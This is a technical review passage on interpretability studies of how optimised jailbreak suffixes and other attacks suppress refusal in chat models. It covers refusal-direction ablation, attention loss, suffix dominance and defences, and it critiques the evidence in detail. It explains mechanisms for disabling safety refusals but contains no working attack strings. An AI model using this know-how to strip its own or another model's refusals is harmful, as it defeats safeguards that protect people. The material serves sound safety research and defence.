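A probe's accuracy may also fall to chance after a change of channel because its threshold is in the wrong place. A probe classifies activations by whether their position along a direction is above or below a threshold. If the new channel shifts all the activations far enough along that direction, they all land on one side of the threshold, and accuracy on a balanced set is 0.50 even if the direction still ranks every malicious prompt above every harmless one. A suffix could cause the same kind of shift in a probe trained on plain requests. Researchers can check for this by measuring how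 often the probe ranks a harmful request above a harmless one when both carry a suffix, since that measurement doesn't use the threshold.

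## What happens to the refusal direction when a suffix is added?

Any two groups of requests give a difference in means, even if that difference has no effect on what the model does. Arditi and colleagues looked for a difference between harmful and harmless requests that controls refusal. They found one in each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. They then measured how an optimised suffix affects this difference in the smallest of the 13.

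### Finding the direction and testing it

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the activations in every layer at each template token after the request. For each token and layer, they took the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens yields 160 candidates. They tested each candidate on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless requests, looking for one that stops refusals when removed, causes them when added, and otherwise changes the model's behaviour as little as possible. The chosen candidate is the refusal direction $r$, and its layer is $l^*$.

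Ablation removes the component along $r$ at every position and in every layer, after the attention step as well as after the MLP step, so the model never gets to hold it. Addition happens in one layer only, though at all positions:

$$x' = x + r \quad \text{in layer } l^*$$

Here $r$ keeps its original length, which is the distance between the average harmless activation and the average harmful activation. Adding $r$ to the harmless average therefore gives the harmful average.

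Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from the test set JailbreakBench. With $r$ ablated, they refused far fewer and gave answers that Llama Guard 2 judged unsafe. Adding $r$ made them refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". This reply suggests that the direction may represent danger as well as refusal, and other researchers have since tried to separate the two.

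Ablation did not always end refusal, which suggests that Llama-2 can sometimes refuse without this direction. Arditi and colleagues built an equivalent change into the weights of several models and tested them on 159 requests from HarmBench, another test set. Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation), but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. The system prompt made little difference in Qwen 7B.

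A suffix can change much less than ablation can, because it leaves the full component along $r$ in place at the request positions. It can prevent refusal only through its effects at later positions.

### One suffix in one small model

Arditi and colleagues tested a single optimised suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refuses and ran each one alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. They also ran 128 harmless requests for comparison. In every run they measured the cosine similarity between the activation at the last position and the refusal direction.

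The cosine similarity with the refusal direction was high for the harmful requests and stayed high with a random string attached. With the optimised suffix, it fell to about the level of the harmless requests.

To find the source of the drop, they used direct attribution to identify the eight attention heads that write most strongly along the refusal direction on harmful requests. With the suffix in place, these heads wrote much less along that direction. They also attended mostly to the suffix, whereas they normally attend mostly to the request. Neither effect was nearly as strong with the random strings.

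These two observations fit together because a request token's contribution through a head depends on its attention weight and its content, and the suffix cannot change the content. If the request contributes less through that head, its weight must have fallen. The head's total output also includes what the suffix tokens contribute, so the attention weights don't fully explain how that output changes. Ben-Tov and colleagues later examined the shift of attention on a much larger scale.

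Arditi and colleagues say that they studied one model and one suffix and do not fully explain how suffixes work. Their comparison with random strings rules out extra length and gibberish in general as explanations. But they did not include optimised suffixes that failed, so the experiment cannot distinguish the effects that make a suffix succeed from those that any optimised suffix would have. They also did not test whether the drop causes the model to stop refusing, for example by restoring the lost component at the last position with the suffix in place and checking whether the model refuses again.

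Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) soon made a much stronger claim in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They claimed that adversarial attacks share a universal mechanism, which is to ablate the refusal direction. Searching for attack strings during training is slow, so they instead ablated the direction and trained the model to stay safe anyway. This made three models considerably more robust against a wide range of attacks and took much less computation than existing methods.

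That result is good evidence that losing the direction matters in practice, but weaker evidence that all attacks work this way, since training a model to cope with one crude disturbance may also help it cope with others. The result also suggests that a model can learn to refuse by another route, because the trained models became safer under a procedure that removes the usual one.

### What a falling cosine can mean

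The cosine between an activation and the refusal direction is the activation's projection onto that direction divided by the activation's length. The cosine can fall because the projection shrinks or because the rest of the activation grows. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) measured these two changes separately in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*.

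Let $a_i$ be the activation for request $i$ alone, $a_{ij}$ the activation for the same request with suffix $j$, and $v$ the refusal direction. Ball and colleagues take all activations in the layer that the direction came from, at the token that ends the instruction. Refusal connectivity measures how strongly the bare request already activates the direction:

$$s_i = a_i \cdot v$$

Suffix push is the amount by which the suffix lowers this:

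$$\Delta_{ij} = a_i \cdot v - a_{ij} \cdot v$$

Orthogonal shift is the size of the change in everything else. With $p(a)$ as the part of $a$ that lies along $v$,

$$\delta^{\perp}_{ij} = \big\lVert \big(a_{ij} - p(a_{ij})\big) - \big(a_i - p(a_i)\big) \big\rVert$$

If $v$ has length one, then by Pythagoras the squared length of the total change a suffix makes is the squared push plus the squared shift.

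Suppose activations had only three numbers and the refusal direction were (1, 0, 0). An activation's refusal component would then be its first number.

| Run | Activation | Refusal component | Push | Orthogonal shift | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| request alone | (4, 1, 0) | 4 | | | 0.97 |
| with suffix A | (1, 1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.30 |
| with suffix B | (4, 1, 8) | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0.44 |

Suffix A removes three quarters of the refusal component. Suffix B removes none of it, but the cosine falls from 4/4.12 to 4/9 because the activation becomes more than twice as long. A lower cosine therefore does not always mean a weaker refusal component, and a plot of cosines alone would make the two suffixes appear to have the same effect.

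Suffix B might still weaken refusal in a different way. Models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families rescale each activation to a standard length before passing it to an attention or MLP layer. Apart from some learned weights, the refusal component that the next layer receives is therefore proportional to the cosine. With suffix B, the residual stream contains as much of the refusal component as before, but the next layer receives less than half as much of it. The projection measures the component in the residual stream, and the cosine more closely reflects what the next layer receives, so it makes sense to report both.

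The drop in cosine similarity that Arditi and colleagues plotted could come from a suffix that shrinks the activation's component along the refusal direction, or from one that enlarges its other components. Their measurements of the eight attention heads help distinguish the two, because direct attribution uses projections, which don't depend on the size of the other components. The heads wrote less along the refusal direction when the suffix was added, so at least part of the drop came from a smaller component along that direction.

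### Ten thousand suffixes for each of two models

Ball and colleagues used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. For Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, they ran the GCG search 100 times per request with different random seeds, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. Repeating the search was impractical for the larger Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B, so they took one suffix per request from an existing archive. They then tested suffixes on requests other than those used in the search, and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 model to judge the results.

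Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A suffix could fail on the request it was made for but work on others. Ball and colleagues found that similarity in meaning between two requests had only a small effect on whether a suffix made for one also worked on the other. They used two measures of similarity, one taken from the model itself and one from a separate language model.

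They also repeated the measurement of Arditi and colleagues with a better comparison. In each model, they tracked the cosine with the refusal direction across layers for the three most and three least successful suffixes. The most successful suffixes lowered it a great deal, while the least successful lowered it only slightly. All six came from the same search, so the search alone doesn't explain the drop. But this comparison still relies on cosines, and three suffixes at each extreme are weak evidence about the thousands in between.

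For those, Ball and colleagues used logistic regression, which predicts the probability $P$ that suffix $j$ works on request $i$:

$$\ln \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_i + \beta_2 \Delta_{ij} + \beta_3 \delta^{\perp}_{ij} + \text{products of each pair}$$

They first rescaled each quantity to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The product terms, which let the effect of one quantity depend on another, were fairly small.

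| Model | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Pseudo R² | Request–suffix pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.43 | 2.46 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 800,000 |
| Vicuna-13B | −1.37 | 1.12 | 0.27 | 0.069 | 8,000 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 (not significant) | 1.34 | 1.20 | 0.21 | 8,000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.30 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 800,000 |

A coefficient of 2.46 means that raising push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by $e^{2.46}$, or about 12, when the other two quantities are average. For Llama 3.2 the factor is about 2.4. Push has a positive coefficient in all four models. It is the largest of the three coefficients in every model except Vicuna, where connectivity's is larger in absolute value. In Llama 2, orthogonal shift matters nearly as much as push.

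When Ball and colleagues predicted success in Vicuna from push alone, the coefficient was −0.05, compared with 1.12 in the joint regression. This can happen because push depends on where a request starts. If two requests have projections of 4 and 8 and a suffix brings both down to 2, the pushes are 2 and 6, although both activations end up at the same level. The request with the higher starting projection has the larger push, so across many requests, push partly measures how hard the request was to begin with. Including connectivity in the same regression corrects for this.

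It also suggests a simpler reading of the table. If the unscaled coefficients of connectivity and push were equal and opposite, the starting level would cancel out:

$$-\beta s_i + \beta (s_i - a_{ij} \cdot v) = -\beta\,(a_{ij} \cdot v)$$

Whether a suffix works would then depend on where the activation ends up along the refusal direction, rather than how far it moved. The opposite signs in the table are consistent with this, but the rescaled coefficients are not enough to confirm it.

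### How much the three measurements leave unexplained

Pseudo R² compares the regression with one that gives every pair the same probability. In the common version by McFadden,

$$R^2_{\text{pseudo}} = 1 - \frac{\ln L_{\text{model}}}{\ln L_{\text{constant}}}$$

where $L$ is the probability that each regression gives to the results that actually occurred. A useless set of measurements scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

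Suppose that 10% of pairs succeed. Someone who knows only this rate gives the actual outcome a probability of 72%, on a geometric average across pairs. Adding the three predictors raises this to 79% for Qwen, where the pseudo R² is 0.28, and to 74% for Vicuna, where it is 0.069. Pseudo R² tends to be lower than ordinary R², the share of variance explained, so 0.28 indicates a better fit than an ordinary R² of 0.28 would. Even for Qwen, though, the three predictors are far from enough to know whether a suffix will work, and for Vicuna they add almost nothing.

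The 800,000 pairs come from at most 100 requests, each paired with thousands of suffixes, so they are far from independent. Any significance test that treats them as independent will make the results look more certain than they are.

Some of what the three measurements leave unexplained may be noise in the outcome. In a separate study, Nguyen and colleagues ran one of their Gemma models twice with the same settings and hardware, and 18 of 256 harmless requests changed from refusal to compliance. Borderline requests will flip like this whatever the suffix does. A judge can also mark down a compliant but useless answer. The rest has to come from things the measurements omit, such as other layers, other positions, and the direction of the orthogonal shift, since the formula uses only the shift's length.

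Ball and colleagues also tested whether the relationships are causal. Rewarding push or orthogonal shift during the search raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 at some reward strengths and lowered it at others. Rewording requests had the expected effect, but it was tiny. Wordings of the same request with a larger projection on the refusal direction were harder to unlock, with correlations of −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2, which account for less than 1% and about 3% of the variation.

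They also tested transfer between models. When suffixes made on Llama 3.2 were tried on Qwen, the coefficients had the same signs as within Qwen, and pseudo R² was 0.27. Too few suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2 for the regression to detect any effect.

### One refusal direction or several

A shift orthogonal to the refusal direction is harmless to refusal only if no orthogonal direction affects refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that many such directions affect it.

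Researchers have also found a refusal direction by adjusting a random vector with gradient descent, instead of taking a difference in means. They trained the vector so that removing it makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it leaves answers to harmless requests unchanged. The last requirement helps exclude other differences between harmful and harmless requests, which a difference in means can pick up. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered Gemma 2 2B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the trained direction lowered it only to 51.4. So when researchers measure a suffix's effect along a difference in means, some of that effect may have little to do with refusal.

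They then looked for whole regions of such directions. For perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ of length one, a cone is the set

$$\Big\{ \textstyle\sum_k \lambda_k b_k \;:\; \lambda_k \ge 0 \Big\}$$

without the zero vector. The weights have to be non-negative because a negative one would push towards compliance. Wollschläger and colleagues trained the vectors so that every direction in the cone would control refusal, and checked by drawing 256 directions from each cone and ablating them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. The worst directions in a cone got worse as they added dimensions, and this happened sooner in the smaller Qwen models.

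A cone with five dimensions does not imply five mechanisms. If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors, ablating $v$ leaves the component along $r$ untouched:

$$r \cdot \big(x - (v \cdot x)\,v\big) = r \cdot x$$

This holds only in the layer where the ablation takes place, since the next layer computes its output from the altered activation. Suppose the next layer adds an amount along $r$ equal to the activation's component along $v$. An activation with 1 along $r$ and 3 along $v$ would normally leave that layer with 4 along $r$, but after ablation of $v$ it leaves with 1. Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of dependence in Gemma 2 2B, where ablating either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

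They therefore introduced a stricter test. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change the cosine between the activations and the other in any layer. By also training for this, they found several refusal directions that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of each other, though each new one had less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together made the model answer more requests it would otherwise refuse, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference in means. If all the directions acted through the same mechanism, ablating the others after the first should have had little further effect.

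Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers together brought no such gain. This suggests that the directions carry much the same signal, which the model passes from layer to layer. Measuring the push in two layers is then closer to measuring one quantity twice than to gathering two independent pieces of evidence. The shared signal also explains why Arditi and colleagues had to ablate in all layers, since later components could otherwise write the signal back.

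I would not take the independent directions as proof of separate mechanisms that the model normally uses, 

because the training could also have found directions that lie idle in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues showed how a trained direction can do this. The targets add to the doubt. Wollschläger and colleagues produced their model answers and model refusals by ablating or adding the difference-in-means direction, so every new direction learned to reproduce the effects of the old one. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They also showed that a search can produce suffixes that suppress one of the independent directions, which means that inputs can reach it, but not that ordinary suffixes do.

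### Different refusals, one shared part

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) addressed the dispute by comparing different kinds of refused request. Besides harmful requests, models also decline, for example, requests that are incomplete, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. The study calculated a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to the rest.

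Adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse nearly everything. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusals they produced. One, derived from requests that treat the model as a person, produced refusals emphasizing that the model is not human. Another, derived from incomplete requests, produced curt replies that the model did not understand.

However, ablating a direction calculated from a single category often failed to stop refusals in a mixed set of requests, but a direction calculated from all 11 categories together stopped 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma.

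A toy model shows how all of this can be true at once. Let the direction for category $c$ be $r_c = s + u_c$, where $s$ is a part that all refusals share and $u_c$ is particular to the category. Let all these parts have length one and be perpendicular to each other. Two categories then have a cosine of

$$\frac{(s + u_c)\cdot(s + u_d)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1}{2},$$

in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues report. Adding any $r_c$ adds the same amount of $s$, so every category's direction causes refusal. Now take a request from category $d$ with the activation $s + u_d$. Ablating $r_c$ leaves half of $s$ in place, which may be enough for the model to go on refusing. The average of all 11 directions is $s$ plus one eleventh of each $u$, and ablating that removes $s$ completely.

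The toy model also offers one reason why push predicts success so imperfectly. A suffix that removed only $u_c$ from the activation $s + u_c$ would halve the activation's projection on $r_c$, from 1.41 to 0.71, but leave the shared part $s$ unchanged. The push would be substantial by Ball and colleagues' measure, but the model might still refuse.

The evidence that the directions steer the models in nearly the same way is weaker than it looks. At the strengths used in the main results, most directions make the models refuse 90 to 100% of both harmful and harmless requests, which is too close to the maximum for differences between directions to show. One exception, the direction for incomplete requests, had almost no effect on Qwen. With it, Qwen refused 50% of the harmful and 47% of the harmless requests in this test set, compared with 50% of each without steering.

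Joad and colleagues write that ablating their main safety direction makes refusals on safety grounds collapse, but in the mixed set it stopped only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma. These two claims seem inconsistent if the mixed set contains many safety refusals. They also averaged over 32 requests per group, while Arditi and colleagues used 128, so noise may explain some of the poor transfer.

For harmful requests, the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction can switch refusal on or off in many models, but other directions may do so too, and a suffix may also disturb other directions. Yu and colleagues' claim of a universal mechanism requires this direction to be the only one involved, and neither the trained directions nor the modest fit of Ball and colleagues' regressions supports that.

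### The direction depends on how the model learned to refuse

Differences between models limit how far a result from one carries over to another, but they don't invalidate a measurement of push, because researchers calculate a new refusal direction for each model. Nguyen and colleagues trained three versions of each of three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, to refuse. One version learned from example answers, another from examples that reason about whether a request is safe before answering, and the third from pairs of better and worse answers, using a method called ORPO.

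In all three base models, the refusal direction depended on the training method. Training on example answers and training with ORPO produced directions more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning examples. In Llama and Qwen models trained on example answers or with ORPO, the direction's strength peaked in the middle-to-late layers (22 to 27 in Llama, 22 to 30 in Qwen) and then declined. With reasoning examples, it rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak. ORPO needs paired answers, so its set of prompts was somewhat different, which may explain a little of its difference from the other methods.

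Measuring push in a single layer works better for a model with a clear peak than for one without. Even when there is a peak, the signal may affect the output more in another layer. When Nguyen and colleagues added the refusal direction to the reasoning-trained Gemma in the layers where it was strongest, the success rate of the attacks they tested fell by 18.8 percentage points, compared with only 5.8 points when they added it in the layers that mattered most in their patching experiments.

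Arditi and colleagues' suffix experiment used a Qwen model trained to refuse by fine-tuning without preference pairs. Nguyen and colleagues tested role-play, encoded text and other handwritten attacks, but no optimised suffixes. No one has yet measured whether a suffix that defeats a reasoning-trained model also lowers activation along the model's refusal direction at the last position, or in which layers.

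## Does a suffix work by taking attention away from the request?

In the experiment by Arditi and colleagues, the eight heads that write most strongly along the refusal direction attended to the suffix instead of the request. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024) reported in *AttnGCG* that during a GCG search on Llama-2-7B, last-layer attention to the suffix rises along with the success rate, while attention to the request tends to fall. A head has a fixed total of attention to distribute, so both results suggest that when the suffix takes most of it, too little of the harmful request reaches the last position to cause a refusal.

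The trouble is that attention weights alone can't confirm this. Take one head at the last position, and let $\beta$ be the share of its attention that goes to the suffix. If the suffix leaves the scores of the other tokens unchanged, all their weights shrink by the factor $1-\beta$. Along the refusal direction, the head then writes

$$(1-\beta)\,p + \beta\,q$$

where $p$ is the amount it would write without the suffix, and $q$ is the average content of the suffix tokens along that direction, weighted by attention.

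Suppose that a head writes $p = 2$ toward refusal without a suffix, and that the suffix then takes $\beta = 0.6$ of its attention. If the suffix tokens are neutral ($q = 0$), the head writes 0.8, and the whole drop comes from lost attention. If they push against refusal ($q = -1$), the head writes 0.2, and a third of the drop comes from the suffix's own content. The suffix tokens may also carry so much information from the request that $q$ is 2 as well, in which case the head still writes 2. A plot of attention weights would look the same in all three cases.

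### How much attention the request loses

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured the loss in four models with seven to nine billion parameters: Gemma2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. For each head in each layer, they added up the attention that the last position gives to the request tokens and divided by the total for the same request alone:

$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{request}} a_j \ \text{(under attack)}}{\sum_{j \in \text{request}} a_j \ \text{(request alone)}}$$

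If the other tokens' scores stay the same, this rate equals $1-\beta$.

They ran GCG on 100 requests and compared the rates at the start and end of the search. In Gemma2-9B, the median rate fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3, and it fell in the other three models too. The suffix had the same number of tokens throughout, so extra length can account for the first loss of 0.2 but not for the further loss of 0.5. This is a useful control for comparing optimised suffixes with unoptimised ones, but it doesn't distinguish a suffix that works from one that fails after an equally long search.

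The median also gives every head equal weight. A head whose attention to the request falls from 0.01 to 0.003 has the same attention rate as one whose attention falls from 0.8 to 0.24, although the first probably drew little information from the request even without the suffix.

Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in two other attacks: AutoDAN, which writes readable text around the request, and many-shot jailbreaking, which puts a series of example conversations before it. Neither attack has a clear series of steps from failure to success, so they created one by replacing different amounts of the finished attack text with the letter "x". As they replaced less of the text, the success rate rose and attention to the request fell. They call this slipping of attention universal.

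However, masking an attack removes everything that makes it work, so any internal change that accompanies a working attack, such as a falling projection onto the refusal direction, would follow the same curve. The experiment shows that loss of attention accompanies success across several attacks. To find out whether the model's reply depends on the attention, researchers have to change the attention directly.

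### Cutting the route to the template tokens

Ben-Tov and colleagues did this on a much larger scale than Arditi and colleagues. For Gemma2-2B, they combined roughly 1,200 suffixes, each made for a single request, with 741 requests, giving nearly 900,000 pairs. They checked their main results on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. They found that the suffix contributes so much to the template tokens just before the reply that it largely determines what the model computes there, a mechanism they call hijacking.

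They began with 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the template tokens to the suffix. Nearly all the attacks then failed.

On its own, that result is not very striking, because if the block covers every layer, the model is almost certain to open with the same refusal it gives to the bare request. Each word of the reply can still attend directly to the suffix, but this is unlikely to change the reply once the model has written "I cannot".

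Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore repeated the knockout with an affirmative opening already written into the reply. This removes the choice between "Sorry" and "Sure", and the rest of the reply can still draw on the suffix directly. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed. This version is more informative because it shows that the model depends on something in the template tokens even after its first few words, and that direct access to the suffix often doesn't make up for losing it.

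The knockout doesn't show whether the suffix works by taking attention away from the request or by adding content of its own. Blocking the suffix undoes both effects, so in the example above, the head's output along the refusal direction rises from 0.2 back to 2. Zeroing the suffix's attention weight after normalization would remove only its content, giving an output of 0.8. If the model still complied at 0.8, the loss of attention would be enough to explain the attack, but if it refused, the attack would need the suffix's content.

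Ben-Tov and colleagues then tested the same route with activation patching. For 300 pairs of one successful and one failed attack, they copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

The more layers the patch covers, the less surprising this result is. The template tokens have the same text in both runs, so they start with the same embeddings. If every attention output at those positions comes from the successful run, then the activation after the first attention step matches that run, and so does the MLP's output, which depends only on that activation. The same argument applies in each later layer. A patch across all layers will therefore reproduce the successful run's first word. It doesn't guarantee the rest of the reply, which also draws on the request and suffix tokens of the failed run. Most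 of the patched runs still went on to give a harmful answer, which suggests that the failed suffix seldom interferes once the template tokens are in the right state.

Together, the two interventions show that most of a suffix's effect passes through a handful of fixed tokens, which is why Ben-Tov and colleagues call the mechanism shallow. The interventions show much less about what those tokens receive.

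### Measuring how far the suffix dominates

A measure of hijacking has to take account of content as well as attention weights. Ben-Tov and colleagues built theirs on the same sum as direct attribution. With $a_j^{(h)}$ and $v_j^{(h)}$ as the weight and content of position $j$ in head $h$, a layer's attention output at the last position is

$$Y = \sum_j Y_j, \qquad Y_j = \sum_h a_j^{(h)}\, v_j^{(h)}.$$

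Each $Y_j$ is the contribution of one token. Adding up the contributions of all tokens in a part $S$ of the prompt, such as the suffix, gives $Y_S$. The dominance score is the length of $Y_S$ along the total, as a fraction of the total's own length:

$$D_S = \frac{Y_S \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

Because the contributions of all parts add up to $Y$, their scores add up to $Y \cdot Y / \lVert Y \rVert^2 = 1$. A part whose contribution opposes $Y$ has a negative score, and another part can then score above 1, so the scores can't always be read as percentages.

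Suppose that activations have only two numbers, that the suffix contributes $(3, 1)$, and that the request contributes $(-1, 1)$. The total is $(2, 2)$, with a squared length of 8. The scores are

$$D_{\text{suffix}} = \frac{3 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 2}{8} = 1, \qquad D_{\text{request}} = \frac{-1 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 2}{8} = 0.$$

The suffix gets all the credit, but the request's contribution is far from zero and supplies half of the total's second number. If a later layer responded only to that number, the request and the suffix would matter equally.

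Suppose the refusal direction is $(-1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The request contributes about 1.41 along it and the suffix about −1.41, so the suffix cancels the refusal signal exactly. The dominance scores would still be 1 and 0 if refusal depended on some other direction that the suffix didn't affect, because dominance measures how well a part of the prompt aligns with the total. A request that scores zero may still contribute a good deal of information to the last position, and the score doesn't show whether the suffix opposes it.

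GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of five other types of suffix. All the suffixes occupied the same place, so placement alone doesn't explain how strongly GCG suffixes influence the last position.

Dominance also varied among the GCG suffixes, and the more dominant ones tended to be more universal. At layer 20 of Gemma2-2B's 26 layers, the correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55, with a confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. This partly explains why some suffixes work on many requests even though each search used only one. When a suffix supplies most of the attention output at the last position, the request contributes less to it, so changing the request should matter less.

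A correlation of 0.55 means that dominance accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in universality, or 22 to 38% over the interval. The relationship is too strong to dismiss as chance, but far too weak to treat dominance and universality as the same property. Differences in search method can't explain it, since all the suffixes came from the same kind of search. But the correlation doesn't establish whether either property causes the other. Suffixes on which the search made unusual progress might be both more dominant and more universal.

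### Turning the dominance down

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether dominance helps an attack succeed or is only a by-product of a successful search, using a defence that weakens the dominant contributions to the template tokens. The defence cut the attacks' success rate from 60% to 9%, 16% and 24% in three tests, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. They also report that the same insight can be used to make suffixes more universal, so strengthening and weakening dominance both have the expected effect.

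This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the contributions directly. It shows that many attacks depend on the contributions the defence weakens, but not that dominance is enough to make an attack work. The attacks that survive may have relied on a different mechanism or on whatever the defence left in place.

Another explanation for the drop is that optimised suffixes are fragile. GCG tunes every token to the exact computation of one model, so almost any disturbance may break the attack, while ordinary prompts survive. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, relies on this by making random changes to several copies of the prompt and combining the replies. Hu and colleagues found that SmoothLLM also shifts attention back to the request, and more so at stronger settings, though it wasn't designed to. The shift and the fall in success occur together, but that doesn't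 show which caused the other. To tell whether the attacks fail because the suffix loses its dominance or because it is fragile, a study would have to weaken other contributions of equal size and check whether the attacks survive. The small loss of ordinary performance is only partial evidence against fragility, since ordinary prompts are less fragile to begin with.

*Attention Slipping* also describes a defence that makes the same problem easier to see. The defence divides the attention scores by a temperature $T$ below 1 before converting them to weights, which increases large weights and reduces small ones. With $T = 0.5$, the new weights are proportional to the squares of the old ones. If one suffix token has a weight of 0.6, one request token 0.3 and one other token 0.1, the new weights are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The request loses attention in this example, and would have gained it only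 if it had started with the larger share.

Hu and colleagues recognise this and give two reasons why the defence might work. Either attention concentrates on the request and the model refuses, or it concentrates on the attack text and the model loses track of the request, giving an answer that is useless to the attacker. The overall success rate can't distinguish between these explanations. Sorting the replies from failed attacks would help, because the first should produce refusals and the second should produce off-topic answers.

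On prompts that had all succeeded before, the defence lowered the success rate to 28% in Gemma2 and 47% in Llama 3.1, but only to 53% in Qwen2.5 and 75% in Mistral. The average quality score for ordinary answers fell from 83.2 to 80.7. SmoothLLM lowered the success rate further, to an average of 29%, but also lowered the quality score to 66.1. If loss of attention had the same role in all four models, one might expect a defence aimed at it to work about equally well in each. However, the temperature differed between models, so the comparison isn't clean.

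*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* gives a possible reason why a few tokens of gibberish can attract so much attention. An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its content seems to warrant. The first token of a prompt, punctuation marks and template tokens often become sinks in ordinary text, and suffix tokens tend to become sinks too. Reducing the influence of these sinks lowered attack success by up to 84%, and increasing it raised success. The 84% figure is the largest reduction, so it doesn't show the typical effect. The paper traces the effect of sinks to the refusal direction, connecting the two main lines of research on suffixes.

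Sinks are also a good reason not to rely on raw attention weights. A head may send most of its attention to a token with very little content and so write almost nothing. If the suffix acted as a sink, it would have a large $\beta$ and a $q$ near zero in the formula at the start of this section. This would be the clearest case of a suffix working by taking attention away. If a suffix token has both a large weight and a large content vector, the attack may instead depend on what the token adds.

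### Whether the suffix pushes against refusal

Ben-Tov and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the magnitude of the suffix's contribution but not its direction relative to refusal. Direct attribution along the refusal direction can address this limitation. They also did not examine the MLPs, which transform whatever attention brings to the template tokens.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, tested Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on the same requests with and without an attack. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered it under attack. Out of about 10,000 attack samples, only 378 pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3 met this condition. Using the same request in both runs controls for topic, but the selection leaves only unusually effective attacks.

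They took the refusal direction from a middle layer and traced it backwards through each attention head's weights, which gave each head its own version of the direction. They then scored each head by how much it writes along its version at the last position. A score of zero is the head's average on harmless requests, and one unit is the standard deviation of its scores on those requests.

In Llama-2, attacks lowered the scores of 20 of the heads that distinguish harmful from harmless requests and raised the scores of 19. In Llama-3, they lowered the scores of 21 and raised those of 17. Scores in a larger group of these heads stayed about the same. More than 60% of the heads with falling scores were in the first four layers, while most of those with rising scores were in layers 5 to 12.

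Yin and colleagues next split each head's score into contributions from request tokens and from attack tokens. The attack tokens contributed a median of about −1.5 in the heads whose scores fell and about +1.5 in the heads whose scores rose. The request tokens contributed about the same in both groups, with medians within ±0.15.

So the attack text's own content matters, and its effect isn't always in the same direction. A head's dominance score would count either contribution if it was aligned with the layer's total. In the earlier formula, $q$ is negative in some heads and positive in others. A suffix could then take the same amount of attention in two heads but weaken refusal in only one.

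The selection of heads explains part of this pattern. Yin and colleagues sorted the heads by whether an attack lowered or raised their scores, and the attack text is the main difference between the runs, so we would expect its contributions to mostly have the matching signs. However, a head's score could also have fallen because its request tokens lost attention while the attack tokens contributed nothing. The large negative contributions rule that out as the full explanation, but loss of attention may still have played a part. We would expect request contributions near zero if the request had lost most of its attention, but to tell how far they had fallen, we would need the same contributions from a run with the request alone.

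There are two more reasons to be cautious about applying the result to suffixes. First, the study pools GCG with AutoDAN, many-shot jailbreaking and another method that rewrites the prompt, so much of the attack text comes before the request or surrounds it. Second, the backward tracing follows only paths that pass through an attention head in every layer. It leaves out the residual stream, through which a head in layer 2 can pass its output directly to layer 12. This makes the directions for heads in the earliest layers the least certain, and those layers contain most of the heads whose scores fell.

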